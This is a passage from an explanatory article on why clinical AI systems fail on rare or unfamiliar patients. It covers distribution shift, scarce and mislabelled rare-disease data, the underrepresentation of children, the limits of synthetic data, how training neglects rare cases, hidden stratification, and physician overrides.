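# Edge cases in clinical AI: why systems fail on rare or unfamiliar patients, and the case for physician override

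## What is an edge case in clinical AI, and what is an override?

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from past patients' records and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation about a new patient. Hospitals use it to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), to read mammograms and retinal photographs, and to identify patients who may soon need a hospital bed. An edge case is a patient or situation that is rare in a system's development data or absent from it. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change the system's output for a particular patient. Overrides are the standard answer to the question of how to protect unusual patients from the system's errors.

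*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes a real edge case. A healthy 23-year-old woman took a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim (trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole) for acne, then developed acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed, fluid-filled lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen. Her blood cultures were negative, and tests for autoimmune disease did not explain her illness. Her physicians suspected an extremely rare reaction to the drug and, as other organs began to fail, considered a lung transplant. The hospital's AI early-warning system never raised an alert.

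Azhir and colleagues attribute the system's failure to alert to its training. Its developers had trained it largely on ARDS that follows sepsis, pneumonia or trauma, and it relied heavily on rising inflammatory markers, positive cultures and a typical pattern of decline. The patient's cultures were sterile. The explanation is plausible, but it is their interpretation of a single event. They name neither the hospital nor the system, and they report no test of this explanation. They also do not claim that an alert would have changed her care, and her physicians already knew how ill she was.

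The reaction is rare. Ahmadi, McArthur and colleagues (2025), in *Trimethoprim-Sulfamethoxazole and Acute Respiratory Failure in Adolescents and Young Adults*, searched two decades of health records in Ontario. Of 44,801 people aged 10 to 24 who started the drug, 15 came to hospital with acute respiratory failure within 30 days. That is roughly one more case for every 4,000 to 5,000 prescriptions than with similar antibiotics. Most of these courses lasted about a week, and acne courses tend to run longer, so the risk for acne patients could be higher. Even so, a developer who gathered the records of 1,000 young Bactrim users would probably find no case among them.

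### Three ways to be an edge case

A rare condition can appear a few times in the training data, which at least gives developers some examples to work with. Azhir and colleagues give the example of giant cell myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that can cause both sides of the heart to fail abruptly. A large cardiac data set might include a few such patients among thousands with ordinary heart attacks, and training tends to improve performance on the common cases at the expense of the rare ones, for mathematical reasons their paper explains. If the early-warning system's data included a handful of drug reactions, the Bactrim patient was an edge case of this kind.

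A common condition can also present in an unusual way. ARDS is common in intensive care, but ARDS with sterile cultures and no infection or injury to cause it is unusual. The data contain plenty of patients with ARDS, but the signs that lead to the diagnosis are unfamiliar in this case, so adding more typical patients would do little to help such a patient.

In other cases, the data never contained anything like the patient or the setting, so adjusting the existing data cannot supply what is missing. Covid-19 in early 2020 is an obvious example, but more ordinary differences can also cause the problem. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that a model trained only on scans from one large cancer centre may fail at a community hospital with different scanners, contrast protocols and patients. Such cases are usually called out-of-distribution because they fall outside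 the training distribution, which is the mix of patients, equipment, practices and outcomes in the data a system learned from.

Only someone with access to the early-warning system's training data can tell which of these descriptions fits the Bactrim patient. Rarity in medicine is a poor guide to whether a patient is an edge case for a model, since an ordinary child is an edge case for a model trained on adults.

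### Three kinds of system

Whether a case is unusual also depends on the software's input. An image classifier takes a scan or photograph and returns a category or a score, so anything that alters the picture can mislead it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the image, and skin-lesion classifiers whose accuracy changed when a surgeon had marked the skin with ink.

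A risk score uses diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and past visits from the health record to produce a probability, or a rank based on one. It depends on what staff recorded and which codes they used at the time. When a hospital switches to the next edition of the international disease codes, the change can disrupt a risk score even if the patients are the same.

Large language models (LLMs), which generate text after training on large amounts of it, are now used in medicine for diagnosis, advice and documentation. A case may be unusual for an LLM because of how the patient describes the symptoms, even if the disease is a textbook one. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that models trained on Western medical data fail to adapt to local dialects and cultural descriptions of symptoms in low- and middle-income countries.

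### Measuring performance on 1,000 patients

A real risk score shows how researchers measure these systems. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs, which estimates each veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, checked its scores against what happened to more than five million veterans a year, counting the top tenth of scores as high risk. Scaled down to 1,000 patients and rounded, the results for the 2016 scores look like this:

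| | Hospitalised or died | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 881 | 900 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition (here, the bad outcome) whom the system flags, which is 18 of 37, or about 49%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag, which is 881 of 963, or about 91%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is 18 of 100, so a clinician should expect about four in five flags from this score to be wrong. The score may still be useful, because flagged veterans had the outcome about nine times as often as the others and an unnecessary phone call is a small burden.

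Two further measures require the system's scores, because the table records only whether each patient was flagged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 40% risk, about 40% of them have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) stress in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*. For example, dividing all of a calibrated model's predicted risks by ten would leave its AUROC unchanged but make the risks far too low.

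All five measures are averages over the whole sample. A condition that affects one patient in several thousand will hardly change any of them, so a system could miss every such patient and keep an excellent AUROC. Detecting this failure requires measuring performance separately in the subgroup, meaning the patients who share the feature. With 15 cases in 44,801, that takes a very large number of records.

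The 2016 figures also favor the algorithm in one respect, because the VA's developers trained it on records from that year. External validation is a harder test, which uses patients from a place or period not used in the system's development. Patients from later years provided such a test.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the patients or conditions present when an AI system was developed and those present when it is used. A shift describes a population rather than a single patient, but it can produce many edge cases. Researchers usually sort shifts by whether the change is in the inputs (X), how often the outcome (Y) occurs, or the relation between X and Y.

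Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X). Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. In their strict definition, the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. Wan and colleagues drop that condition and also count changes in measuring equipment. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* gives an example from breast screening. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, a commercial cancer-detection algorithm's recall rate, the share of women it would have called back for more tests, roughly tripled. The upgrade had changed the images without affecting how many women had cancer, and the algorithm was still using its old threshold.

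Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y). This happened to the VA's score. The share of veterans who were admitted to hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% for the 2016 scores to 3.0% for the 2020 scores. Sensitivity barely changed. But the score flagged the top tenth of patients in both years, so when fewer patients had the outcome, more of the flags were false, and positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Calibration also worsened, because the average predicted risk stayed at 3.7%, which was close to the true rate for the 2016 scores but about a quarter too high for the 2020 scores. The pandemic had also changed the inputs, with more telehealth and different patterns of visits. However, the drift remained when Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the model without the inputs they suspected, which suggests the falling outcome rate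 was the main cause.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), so the same signs come to indicate something different. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a sepsis-alerting model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write that Covid-19 had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 was now often caused by a virus.

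Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. They did not check whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which Wong and colleagues say can explain the higher share. Some of the extra alerts may have been accurate alerts about very ill people, which points to a change in the inputs or the outcome rate at least as much as to a change in what fever means.

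Butler and colleagues say that combined shifts like these are more common in healthcare than pure ones. Knowing the type of shift is also not enough to determine the remedy. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different and reweighting the data, the standard statistical correction, barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient produces different readings. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements, but nobody would learn that from the statistics alone.

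### From advice to autonomous action

An override takes different forms depending on how much the software does before a clinician steps in. *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association code set US physicians use to report their services, sorts AI services on this basis into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An editorial panel revised the appendix in May 2026. For overrides, it is more useful to ask what happens to the patient if the clinician does nothing.

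A clinical decision support system gives the clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation but takes no action itself. The clinician decides what to do about it. Overriding a sepsis alert, for example, means reading it, examining the patient and concluding that she does not have sepsis.

An override is harder to define when the system raises no alert. The early-warning system gave the Bactrim patient's physicians nothing to reject. If the absence of an alert means "no cause for concern", they overrode it when they treated her as gravely ill, but a hospital that counts dismissed alerts would not record this. In the VA table, 19 of the 37 veterans with a bad outcome had no flag, so a clinician who wanted to correct the score would have had to do so unprompted.

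In triage with review, the software sorts patients or scans by urgency and a clinician still looks at each one. The clinician overrides by moving a patient up the list, or by calling a scan abnormal that the software had ranked as routine. The clinician cannot correct a patient's ranking before reaching her, so a patient wrongly placed at the bottom of the list has to wait. The delay may not matter for a slow-growing tumour, but it could decide the outcome for a bleed in the brain.

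An autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. *Valuing diagnostic AI* cites software, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, that reads retinal images and diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, without immediate input from a clinician. The AMA divides its autonomous category into three levels. At level I, the software draws a conclusion that a physician can contest and must act on before anything happens, which in practice is close to advice. At level II, it starts the diagnostic or treatment step but alerts a physician or leaves an opportunity for override. At level III, it starts managing the patient, and a physician who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it, so one who is busy, absent or unaware has in effect accepted the output. *Valuing diagnostic AI* rates clinician involvement on a scale, but a single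 number may not show who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends stating each of these separately.

Rejecting one output is different from switching off a system. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* place the choice to accept, modify or override an output in a "clinical loop", and the decision about which tools a hospital deploys, and where, in a "governance loop". Overriding an output requires knowledge of one patient and leaves the software running unchanged for the next. To shut a system down, a hospital needs evidence of a pattern and someone with authority over the whole institution. At Michigan, the evidence began with nurses who reported too many alerts. The hospital paused the system between three and four weeks after the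 first Covid admission, which stopped any correct alerts along with the false ones.

The mammography algorithm shows why a hospital also needs the power to change a system's settings. At its preset threshold, the algorithm would have recalled 21,929 of 45,444 women, nearly half, while the screening service recalled about 5%. Radiologists could in principle have rejected those recalls one by one. The researchers instead reset the threshold, and the recall rate fell to 13%.

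## Why are rare cases scarce in the data?

The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people. Some people with such a disease never enter the data an AI system learns from. Others enter it under the wrong diagnosis, or are lost when somebody cleans the records. Researchers have measured some of these losses well but have hardly studied others.

### Too few cases to test on

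If a disease affects 1 person in 2,000, a developer with records from 100,000 patients would have about 50 cases. Developers hold back part of their data to test the finished model. Holding back 20% would leave about 40 cases to learn from and 10 to test on.

If the model finds 9 of the 10, its measured sensitivity is 90%. But the exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the model might miss anywhere from almost none to almost half of such patients.

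Estimating a 90% sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes far more cases. The usual approximation, n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², gives 139. At 1 in 2,000, the test set needs about 278,000 patients to include 139 cases. If the test set is still 20% of the data, the developer needs data from about 1.4 million people.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reach the same figure of 139 for software that detects tuberculosis. At the 10% tuberculosis rate in one of their example data sets, about 1,400 men and 1,400 women would be enough to measure each sex separately. Even for this common condition, they suspect that 14 of 21 published data sets are too small for the comparison.

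Hospital records are not a random sample of the population, and a specialist centre may see a particular rare disease in far more than 1 in 2,000 of its patients. But many diseases affect far fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. The rarest affect about 1 person in 2 million, according to *Meeting Patients' Right to the Correct Diagnosis*, and a random set of 100,000 patient records would have a 95% chance of containing no one with a given disease that rare.

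### The wrong diagnosis in the record

A diagnostic model usually learns to predict whatever diagnosis the record contains, so a patient with a rare disease helps it learn that disease only if the record names it. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione et al., 2024) reports a survey of 6,507 people in Europe with a confirmed rare disease, or their relatives. The median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was about nine months, but a quarter of patients waited five years or more, which raised the average to 4.7 years. Patients whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 had a median wait of more than five years.

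During that wait, a patient's record holds no diagnosis or a false one. Faye and colleagues found that doctors had misdiagnosed 73% of the patients at least once, a figure that includes times when doctors ignored the symptoms or attributed them to psychological causes. A false label removes one of the few examples of the disease from a developer's data and adds an example that looks like the disease but carries another name.

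The survey relies on memory, and Faye and colleagues recruited largely through patient organisations and social media, where people who searched longer for a diagnosis may be more likely to respond. On the other hand, the survey leaves out people who are still undiagnosed. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* reports a similar average delay, 4.8 years, for 324 patients at six reference centres in Galicia.

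A correct diagnosis can still be lost when a hospital codes it. *Coding undiagnosed rare disease patients in health information systems* reports that 8% of rare diseases have their own code in ICD-10, the tenth edition of the international disease codes. Spain uses a more detailed version, but *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification of Diseases* reports that researchers there could match 5,664 rare diseases to only 1,700 codes, an average of more than three diseases per code. A developer who selects patients by code therefore gets a mix of diseases and would have to read the doctors' notes to separate them.

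### Children

Entry criteria exclude some patients from the data. UK Biobank, one of the most heavily used research collections, recruited only people aged 40 to 69. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* looked at 38 clinical studies of medical devices, not all of them AI, and found that 23 enrolled no children or almost certainly none. Only four enrolled more than one child.

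Children, for example, are scarce in public medical imaging data. Erdman, Heller and colleagues reviewed 180 public data sets in a 2025 preprint, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, and could estimate the share of children in 117 of them. Children made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, or 0.9%. In seven US health systems, children accounted for 4% of imaging examinations. The comparison is rough because one figure counts patients and the other examinations, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

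The gap also varies by type of image. There were about 6 adult images for each child's image in ultrasound, 302 in CT, and 2,456 in retinal photographs. Even the lower ratios can mislead. A single data set made for estimating bone age supplied 70% of the children's X-rays, and a model won't learn much about children's lungs from it. Developers who want to correct for age often can't, because the ages are missing. Of 16 data sets that repackaged older public ones, eight omitted patients' ages that their sources had listed.

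Erdman and colleagues also trained models to recognise an enlarged heart on adult chest X-rays and ran them on healthy children aged 10 and under. A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, and the younger the child, the more often the models classified a healthy heart as enlarged. The children's X-rays came from one hospital in Vietnam, so an unfamiliar hospital could explain some of the false alarms, but it would not easily explain why they were more common in younger children.

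Few AI medical devices on the market are meant for children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 952 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list in November 2024. Of these, 42 (4.4%) had labels that specifically covered patients under 18, and five were made only for children. Another 565 had labels that did not mention age.

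Other counts are higher. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found paediatric indications for 30 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 18%. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of a paediatric device. Zapotoczny and colleagues excluded 102 devices with a general label such as "all ages", and including them would raise their figure to 15%. None of the 102 listed a registered clinical trial that would let a doctor check whether the manufacturer had tested the device on children.

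### Incomplete and identifiable records

Researchers usually discard patients whose records look incomplete. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four large databases. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre with records on 4 million patients, requiring at least one recorded medication left 33% of patients, and requiring six years of observation left 18%. Black patients were significantly more likely than white patients to be excluded under 16 of the 19 filters.

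Acitores Cortina and colleagues did not measure how the filters affect people with rare diseases, and they could either favour or disadvantage them. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. A filter that requires plenty of data therefore favours sick patients, and someone with a long-standing rare disease might pass it easily. The Bactrim patient might be excluded, because a healthy young woman has little reason to see a doctor.

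When patients go from one specialist to another, each hospital may hold only part of their record. Of the patients Faye and colleagues surveyed, 22% saw at least eight health professionals before getting a diagnosis. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* compared OneFlorida+, a network of US health records, with insurance claims. It found that 92% of patients scored below 50% on an index of how much of their care the network's records captured.

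Some exclusions are mistakes. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* reports that wards may record the same ventilator or catheter under different items. If an extraction misses one of these items, it drops the admissions recorded under it, and the researcher often has no way of noticing.

Together, these losses can leave very few cases. At the European survey's rate, about 26 of the 50 cases in 100,000 records would be correctly diagnosed within a year of their first symptoms. If the medication filter then removed the same proportion of them as it did of patients at Cedars-Sinai, eight or nine would remain, and fewer than two of those would be in the test set. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the rates come from different populations and patients with rare conditions may pass the filter more often than others.

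Privacy rules remove more rare cases, though the evidence on this is thin and published estimates of how many are hard to find. US law requires organisations to use no more patient data than they need and to guard against anyone re-identifying patients in de-identified records. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) notes that these duties also apply to AI. Removing the name does little to protect an unusual patient's identity. Anyone who had heard of the Bactrim patient, for example, would recognise her record. The safe course for a hospital is to delete such a record, merge the diagnosis into a broader category, or withhold data on any group below a minimum size, and all three affect rare patients most.

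### The same few hospitals

*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult intensive care published between mid-2020 and mid-2024. Of the 1,215 that developed a model, 562 (46%) used a version of MIMIC, a public database of patients from one Boston hospital. Another 447 (37%) used data from the participating hospital's own systems.

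Reliance on one database matters more for rare patients than for common ones, because hundreds of studies can draw on the same set of patients. If a drug reaction occurred twice or never in that Boston intensive care unit, nearly half of this literature includes at most those two cases, however many papers appear. Those studies also lack data from any monitor the hospital never bought. The skew is also international, since Chen, Li and Lin found no study from a low-income country among the 171 they reviewed, according to the blogger zachevans.

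External validation would expose some of these gaps, but only 302 of the 1,263 studies (24%) reported any. The share rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% by 2024. Berkhout and colleagues also found that only 25 studies had brought a model into a clinical setting, so the review covers what researchers build more than what hospitals use. Products on the market have been through a regulator, so one might hope their data are better.

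### What the makers of authorised devices report

Outsiders can't tell how well most authorised products work on any particular group. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for 903 devices on the FDA list. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices. Of those, 145 (29%) came with information on sex subgroups and 117 (23%) on age subgroups.

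Few published studies of commercial radiology AI report how well it performs on subgroups of patients. Walston and colleagues collected 545 validation studies, and only 77 gave both the number of patients in a subgroup and the product's performance on them. Eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results than older ones. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product in Japan with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

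The FDA summaries for 2024 include slightly more information about who was in the tests. Almarie and colleagues found patients' sex in 73 of 168 summaries (43%) and race or ethnicity in 26 (15%). But knowing that a test included women doesn't tell us how the device performed on them. The FDA's list has since passed 1,250 devices, according to Chambers, so all these counts leave out the most recent products.

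Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity a product could have for a group as 1 − (1 − S)/x, where S is the product's overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of patients. (Strictly, x should be the group's share of patients who have the condition.) One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of patients, so its sensitivity for women could in principle have been as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of patients, it could have been zero.

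A model could miss every case in a group if the group's share of all cases is smaller than the model's overall miss rate. A model with 90% sensitivity misses 10% of cases, so it could miss all of any group that makes up less than 10%. Age and sex subgroups are easy to check because almost every hospital records them and they are usually large. A rare variant of a disease will nearly always be small enough to be missed entirely.

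### Registries and shared records

The obvious remedy is to combine records from more hospitals. Ten hospitals with 100,000 records each would together have about 500 cases of the 1-in-2,000 disease, compared with about 50 at each one. The combined data would also reflect different scanners, clinical habits and local populations, differences that more data from one hospital can't capture. If a patient has been to several of the hospitals, linking her records can also reconstruct her history.

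Very large cohorts can make even rarer conditions measurable. *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* used Our Future Health, a British research programme, to count cases of 187 rare and less common conditions. If its participants resembled the general population, 1.9 million people would include 950 with a 1-in-2,000 disease and 139 with a disease that affects about 1 in 13,700. The actual count will be lower for some diseases because it relies on hospital admissions and ICD-10 codes. It misses people who never had an inpatient stay and can't separately identify diseases that lack their own code.

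A disease registry avoids much of that trouble, because specialists enter patients whose diagnosis they have confirmed. Italy has one for chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyradiculoneuropathy (CIDP), a rare immune disease of the nerves. But strict diagnostic criteria can exclude atypical patients, and a registry of one disease has few examples of the conditions doctors confuse with that disease. For a study of diet and CIDP, the Italian researchers had to recruit the patients' partners as a comparison group. Partners are a suitable comparison for studying diet, but a diagnostic model also needs patients with other nerve diseases.

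Privacy law limits how far registries can share what they have.

### Synthetic cases

Synthetic data are artificial patient records that a statistical or AI model generates after learning the patterns in real ones. In *Privacy-preserving synthetic data from a national CIDP registry* (2026), Signori, Schirinzi and colleagues made a synthetic copy of that diet study, which had 195 patients and 195 partners. Their software generated each artificial person's answers one at a time, predicting each answer from the ones before it.

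The artificial copy reproduced the original study's main findings, such as the link between eating fish and a lower risk of CIDP, without duplicating any real record. The largest differences, about 6 percentage points, were in how often people ate foods such as meat and cheese, where the software had slightly smoothed out the extremes. Other researchers can now analyse the copy without access to the patients' own records, which is a real help with a disease this rare, but all of its data still comes from the same 390 people.

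Some researchers go further and use synthetic data to enlarge a sample. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?* reports a synthetic population four times the size of the original group of patients, with reasonable accuracy. Adding synthetic cases to the training data may help a model trained on too few real ones, much as giving the real cases more weight may. Adding them to the test data can mislead, because it makes the results look more certain than they are. In the earlier example, the model found 9 of 10 cases. If a developer expanded those 10 cases to 40 and the model found 36, the 95% interval would appear to narrow to between 76% and 97%. But the evidence would still come from only 10 patients, so the interval should still start at about 55%.

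Synthetic cases cannot supply variation that nobody has recorded, because the generator learns only from recorded patients. It can recombine their features or fill in values between them. If every recorded patient with a drug reaction had a fever, the generator has no basis for producing one without a fever, or for estimating how common such patients are. *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* makes the same point about augmentation, the simpler practice of altering existing examples. Rotating an MRI slice gives a model another view of the same tumour but no information about other kinds of tumour.

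*Synthetic data generation* overstates its case when it argues that synthetic data remove the need to wait for real data from several countries and institutions. A generator could draw on published case reports or physiology as well as hospital records, but someone must first have observed and recorded the missing variation. Scientists were still describing 250 to 280 new rare diseases a year when *Meeting Patients' Right to the Correct Diagnosis* appeared, and no generator could have produced patients with those diseases before they were described.

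Careless use of synthetic data can also remove rare findings present in the real data. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on real clinical text, had them write new text, and trained fresh copies on that text alone. They repeated this for four generations. The vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the last generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample of reports they checked, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

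No hospital trains a model purely on another model's output, so this is a worst case. A milder version could happen unintentionally, because the notes that generative AI drafts go into the records that later models will learn from. Nearly a third of US hospitals already use generative AI in clinical work, according to figures that He and colleagues cite. In their experiments, generating more synthetic text did not prevent the loss, but mixing in real records and filtering the synthetic ones for quality preserved much of the variety.

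## Why does training neglect the rare cases that are in the data?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn a patient's record into a prediction, until the predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Developers usually measure the fit by the average error over all patients. If ten of the 1,000 patients in a data set have a rare condition, those ten have little effect on the average.

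### Minimising the average error

Azhir and colleagues write the goal of training as:

θ* = arg min E[L(y, f_θ(x))]

Here x is the information in the patient's record, y is the outcome, and f_θ(x) is the prediction of a model with parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the outcome. E stands for the average over patients, and θ* is the set of parameters that makes this average smallest. If the patients fall into groups, the average splits up like this:

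average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × (average loss in group g)

A group of n_g patients out of n therefore has weight n_g/n. The formula has no term for the danger of missing a case.

Suppose 990 patients have a 5% risk of dying and 10 have a 60% risk, but their recorded features are identical. The model has to predict the same risk for all of them. Under the usual loss functions, the best prediction is the overall death rate, (990 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.60) / 1,000, or 5.55%. This is perfectly calibrated over the whole group and nearly right for the 990, but it is less than a tenth of the true risk for the other ten.

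The developer could count each rare patient ten times. The best prediction then becomes (49.5 + 60) / (990 + 100), or about 10%. That is still far too low for the ten rare patients, whose risk is 60%, and it is about twice the 5% risk of everyone else. To raise the prediction to 50%, the developer would have to count each rare patient about 446 times, and the model would then also predict a 50% chance of death for the 990 low-risk patients.

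A recorded feature that distinguished the ten patients would help much more. A sufficiently flexible model could then predict 5% for one group and 60% for the other, and those predictions would minimize average error without any reweighting. The 60% estimate would still be uncertain because it would be based on only ten patients.

### The gradient argument

Azhir and colleagues argue that the neglect of rare cases follows from the mathematics of training. Most models learn by gradient descent. The software calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as each parameter changes, takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. If a fraction π of patients are rare, Azhir and colleagues state that:

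‖E_rare[∇L]‖ ≤ π/(1 − π) × ‖E_common[∇L]‖

Rare patients contribute at most π/(1 − π) times as much to a training step as common patients do, where π is the fraction of patients who are rare. If 1% of patients are rare, this limit is 1/99.

They give no proof, and the inequality does not hold in general. The rare group's contribution is π times its average gradient per patient, and the common group's is (1 − π) times its own average. The inequality therefore holds only if the average gradient is no larger for rare patients than for common ones. That may be true at the start of training, when the model is wrong about everyone. As the model fits the common patients, their gradients shrink, while those of badly predicted rare patients stay large. At the minimum the total gradient is zero, so the two contributions are equal in size and opposite in direction.

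With the standard loss for probabilities, a group's average gradient (on the log-odds scale) is the prediction minus the group's true risk. In the worked example, at a prediction of 5.55%, that is 0.0055 for the common patients and −0.5445 for the rare ones. Each rare patient has 99 times the effect of a common one, but there are 99 times as many common patients, so the two groups' total effects cancel. The rare patients still lose out, as Azhir and colleagues conclude, but their individual gradients are large.

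Large neural networks can also fail new rare patients after learning to classify the rare cases in their training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on bird photographs, celebrity faces and pairs of sentences. Waterbirds usually appeared against water in the bird data, and the group showing them on land had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. After ordinary training, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training cases in every group. On new cases, their accuracy in the worst group was 60% for birds, 41% for faces and 66% for sentences, compared with averages of 97%, 95% and 83%.

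The networks had fitted the rare training cases almost perfectly, but in ways that did not carry over to new cases. Once the error on a case is close to zero, giving that case more weight has little effect. The data were not medical, but a hospital's network could fit its few cases of drug reactions in the same way, for example by relying on an irrelevant detail in each record.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact's expected gradient is proportional to how often it appears in the training text, and that updates from common material can overwrite what a model has learned about rare facts. But they also cite evidence that larger models lose fewer of those rare facts.

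### Hidden stratification

A good overall score can hide a group of cases on which the model does badly. This can happen when a single label, such as "fracture", covers several distinct kinds of case and the model fails on one that nobody has labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

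One network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network's sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. It missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall.

Rarity was only part of the reason. On the smallest group, 29 fractures just below the hip joint, the network's sensitivity was 95.7%, not significantly worse than its overall figure. In a second data set, of bone and joint X-rays, the network did worst on degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three labelled subgroups. Its AUROC there was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall, and only 60% of those images were originally labelled abnormal.

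One worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A widely copied chest X-ray model had an overall AUROC of 0.87 for the condition, but the figure was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, which is the treatment, and 0.77 for patients without one. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The model therefore did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

Checking age and sex may not reveal a problem like this. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the share of retinopathy cases a model missed differed by 43 percentage points between two age groups but by only 3 points between the sexes, so a developer who checked only sex would have missed the larger gap. Accuracy can hide a failure even within a subgroup. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), one model was 89% accurate for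 men with a high body mass index but detected only 10% of those who had the condition. Accuracy can stay that high when most people in a subgroup don't have the condition.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subgroups. Doctors can list the subtypes in advance and label the test set, but they may not think of the one that matters. Doctors can also look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the role of chest drains was noticed, but a very rare subgroup may produce too few errors to show a pattern. Finally, software can group similar cases and compare error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the collapsed lungs in a high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. On the bone X-rays, the clusters barely differed.

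Automatic grouping usually relies on the network's internal features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If one of those differences causes the errors, the internal features may not contain it.

### A competition on rare findings

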